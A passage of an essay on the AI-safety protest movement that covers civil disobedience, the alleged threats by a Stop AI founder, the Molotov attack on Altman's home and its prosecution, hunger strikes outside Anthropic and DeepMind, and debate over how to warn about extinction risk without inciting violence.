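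Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence to change a law or policy, usually while accepting the punishment. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that researchers' and campaigners' repeated warnings are ignored because powerful interests profit from the technology. Other movements in that position have used sit-ins and blockades. Yudkowsky values predictability in law, and civil disobedience shares this feature, since a company can predict roughly what a sit-in will involve and nobody has to fear for their life. The method still has few supporters. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported arrests on 19 November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described the demonstrators as AI researchers and members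 of the community.

Goldman reports that in late 2025 Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning its rule of nonviolence. He then disappeared. In November, callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Nobody is known to have been harmed at the offices, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders from the group in 2025.

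A nonviolent group that takes in angry and frightened people risks one of them rejecting its rules, but it can also be the first to notice when that happens. A group that refused to work with outsiders, including the companies it opposes, could not have passed on a warning as Krueger did.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to prosecutors, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was injured at either place. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The federal complaint alleges that he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

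*Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (SF District Attorney, 2026) announced the state charges, which concern Altman and a security guard. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists two federal charges, attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to the Associated Press (2026). His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and had not meant to harm anyone, and called the charges excessive.

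His mental health has been central to the case. Courthouse News reported that the prosecution accused the defence of blacking out most of a doctor's report, and the defence said it had handed over everything it intended to use. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

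PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their online forums. Goldman reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over two years. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI found no explicit call for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him that it would, and he stopped posting there.

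The attack supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. OpenAI kept developing AI, while Elmore, who was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to answer questions about a man she didn't know. Moderates are least likely to benefit from a radical flank when the two are easily confused, and these two organisations had similar names. One case can't show how much support the movement lost, and Mowshowitz found that some people with no apparent connection to AI safety had cheered the attack on Instagram, which he considered the most frightening reaction.

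### Hunger strikes

A hunger striker harms only themselves, so the objections to attacking or robbing other people don't apply. Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices in September 2025, after delivering a letter that asked Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. For *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), the San Francisco Standard interviewed two of the three men then on hunger strike in those cities. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. His protest drew press coverage, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

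Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, joined Reichstadter from outside DeepMind's London office but made a more modest request. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within weeks. If one company stopping alone would achieve little, as Yudkowsky argues, then Trazzi's demand was better chosen than Reichstadter's. A company gives up little at the time it promises to stop if the others do, and the promise makes a later agreement somewhat easier to reach.

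Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He objects to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that several people joined him on Thanksgiving Day at a table set with empty plates. By 2 December he was on his tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

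TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions Callender published, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could end it by halting all its AI research and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. The strike would also end if governments ratified a treaty halting AI development, if California or the federal government stopped recursive self-improvement, if Callender found a better use for his time, or if his health fell below limits he has set for himself.

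Critics of the 2025 hunger strikes doubted that they could work. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* reasoned that a hunger strike must either attract public attention or force someone to act. The commenter ruled out the second and thought the first highly unlikely, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and the protest would mostly reach people who already agreed. The prediction about attention was too pessimistic, since several national outlets covered the strikes, but that coverage does not show that the strikes forced anyone to act. Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, but he gave other reasons for it.

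A participant in the discussion of *Action is better than inaction* defended the strikes as a way to make extinction from AI a normal subject of public debate. The critic agreed that hunger strikes can be powerful but complained that nobody knew what would end these. Callender's list addresses that complaint and also lets him give up without feeling that he has betrayed the cause.

Another critic wanted the community to assume that most people who decide to sacrifice their lives have miscalculated, especially if others who share their values disagree. This is good advice, because the unilateralist's curse applies to sacrifices too. Pessimists may also undervalue their own health because they expect to die soon.

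A hunger striker's leverage depends partly on who is responsible for keeping them alive. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland. The British government could not avoid blame because it had custody of them, and it made some concessions after the strike ended. Anthropic has no such responsibility for a hunger striker outside its office, so Callender relies on embarrassing the company instead. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days.

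A long hunger strike would be dangerous. The first of the Irish prisoners to die had lasted 66 days, but another died after only 46. A short strike with a fixed end can draw attention at limited risk, which was the aim of the four-day fast by Callender's companion Sky Parker. If a strike continues until a company gives in, the company decides how long it lasts, and it may reasonably refuse to reward a threat of self-harm in case others copy it.

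### Whether to speak openly about poor odds

People who think humanity will probably die have to consider whether to say so if their warnings may lead a few listeners to violence. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone is "driven to extreme action". She thinks apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose, even if it never mentions violence. After the attack, Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. He was referring to a critical magazine article about him, which he called incendiary, though he later said he regretted his choice of words.

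Weiss-Blatt's concern is reasonable. People may conclude that they have nothing to lose if they hear that everyone will soon die, that certain people are to blame, and that peaceful efforts will almost certainly fail. Very low odds of success strengthen the last claim, so a pessimist has more reason to be careful than someone who only thinks the risk is too high.

It is hard to show that a warning about AI risk caused an attack. Suppose one person in ten million will attack somebody over a public issue, whatever anyone says. A warning heard by 100 million people will reach about ten such people, and one of them may adopt its language. To show that the warning made violence more likely, a critic would have to compare its audience with similar people who never heard it. A frightening warning might still do harm by influencing an attacker's choice of target, even if it didn't make the attacker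 violent.

Yudkowsky thinks a movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, but that mental illness is too common for any movement to succeed every time. He argues that if a society silenced every warning that might lead a disturbed person to act, it could not discuss any serious danger. Krueger calls it a double standard to blame people who warn about AI for an attack, since the public rarely blames other movements for an attacker. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse campaigns for regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. He warned that ignoring concerns about technology can feed resentment, and gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

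Silence would also do harm. If the danger is real, people need to know about it to support a law against it. And a falsely optimistic estimate would damage trust, as other lies about the odds do.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to speak. Mowshowitz asks people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He defends giving a probability of doom, or saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Those statements describe a cause and its effect without assigning guilt to particular people. He also criticised PauseAI's statement on the attack for describing the group as the peaceful path that prevents such extreme situations, which he thought could inflame matters further.

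Some listeners would still work out whom to blame despite his distinction, since the people who run the AI companies are well known. But speakers lose little by observing it, because an insult adds nothing to a warning. They can also explain why violence would make survival less likely, which is part of an honest account of the odds. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack had made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". People who have just heard that humanity will probably fail may need such an alternative more than reassurance.
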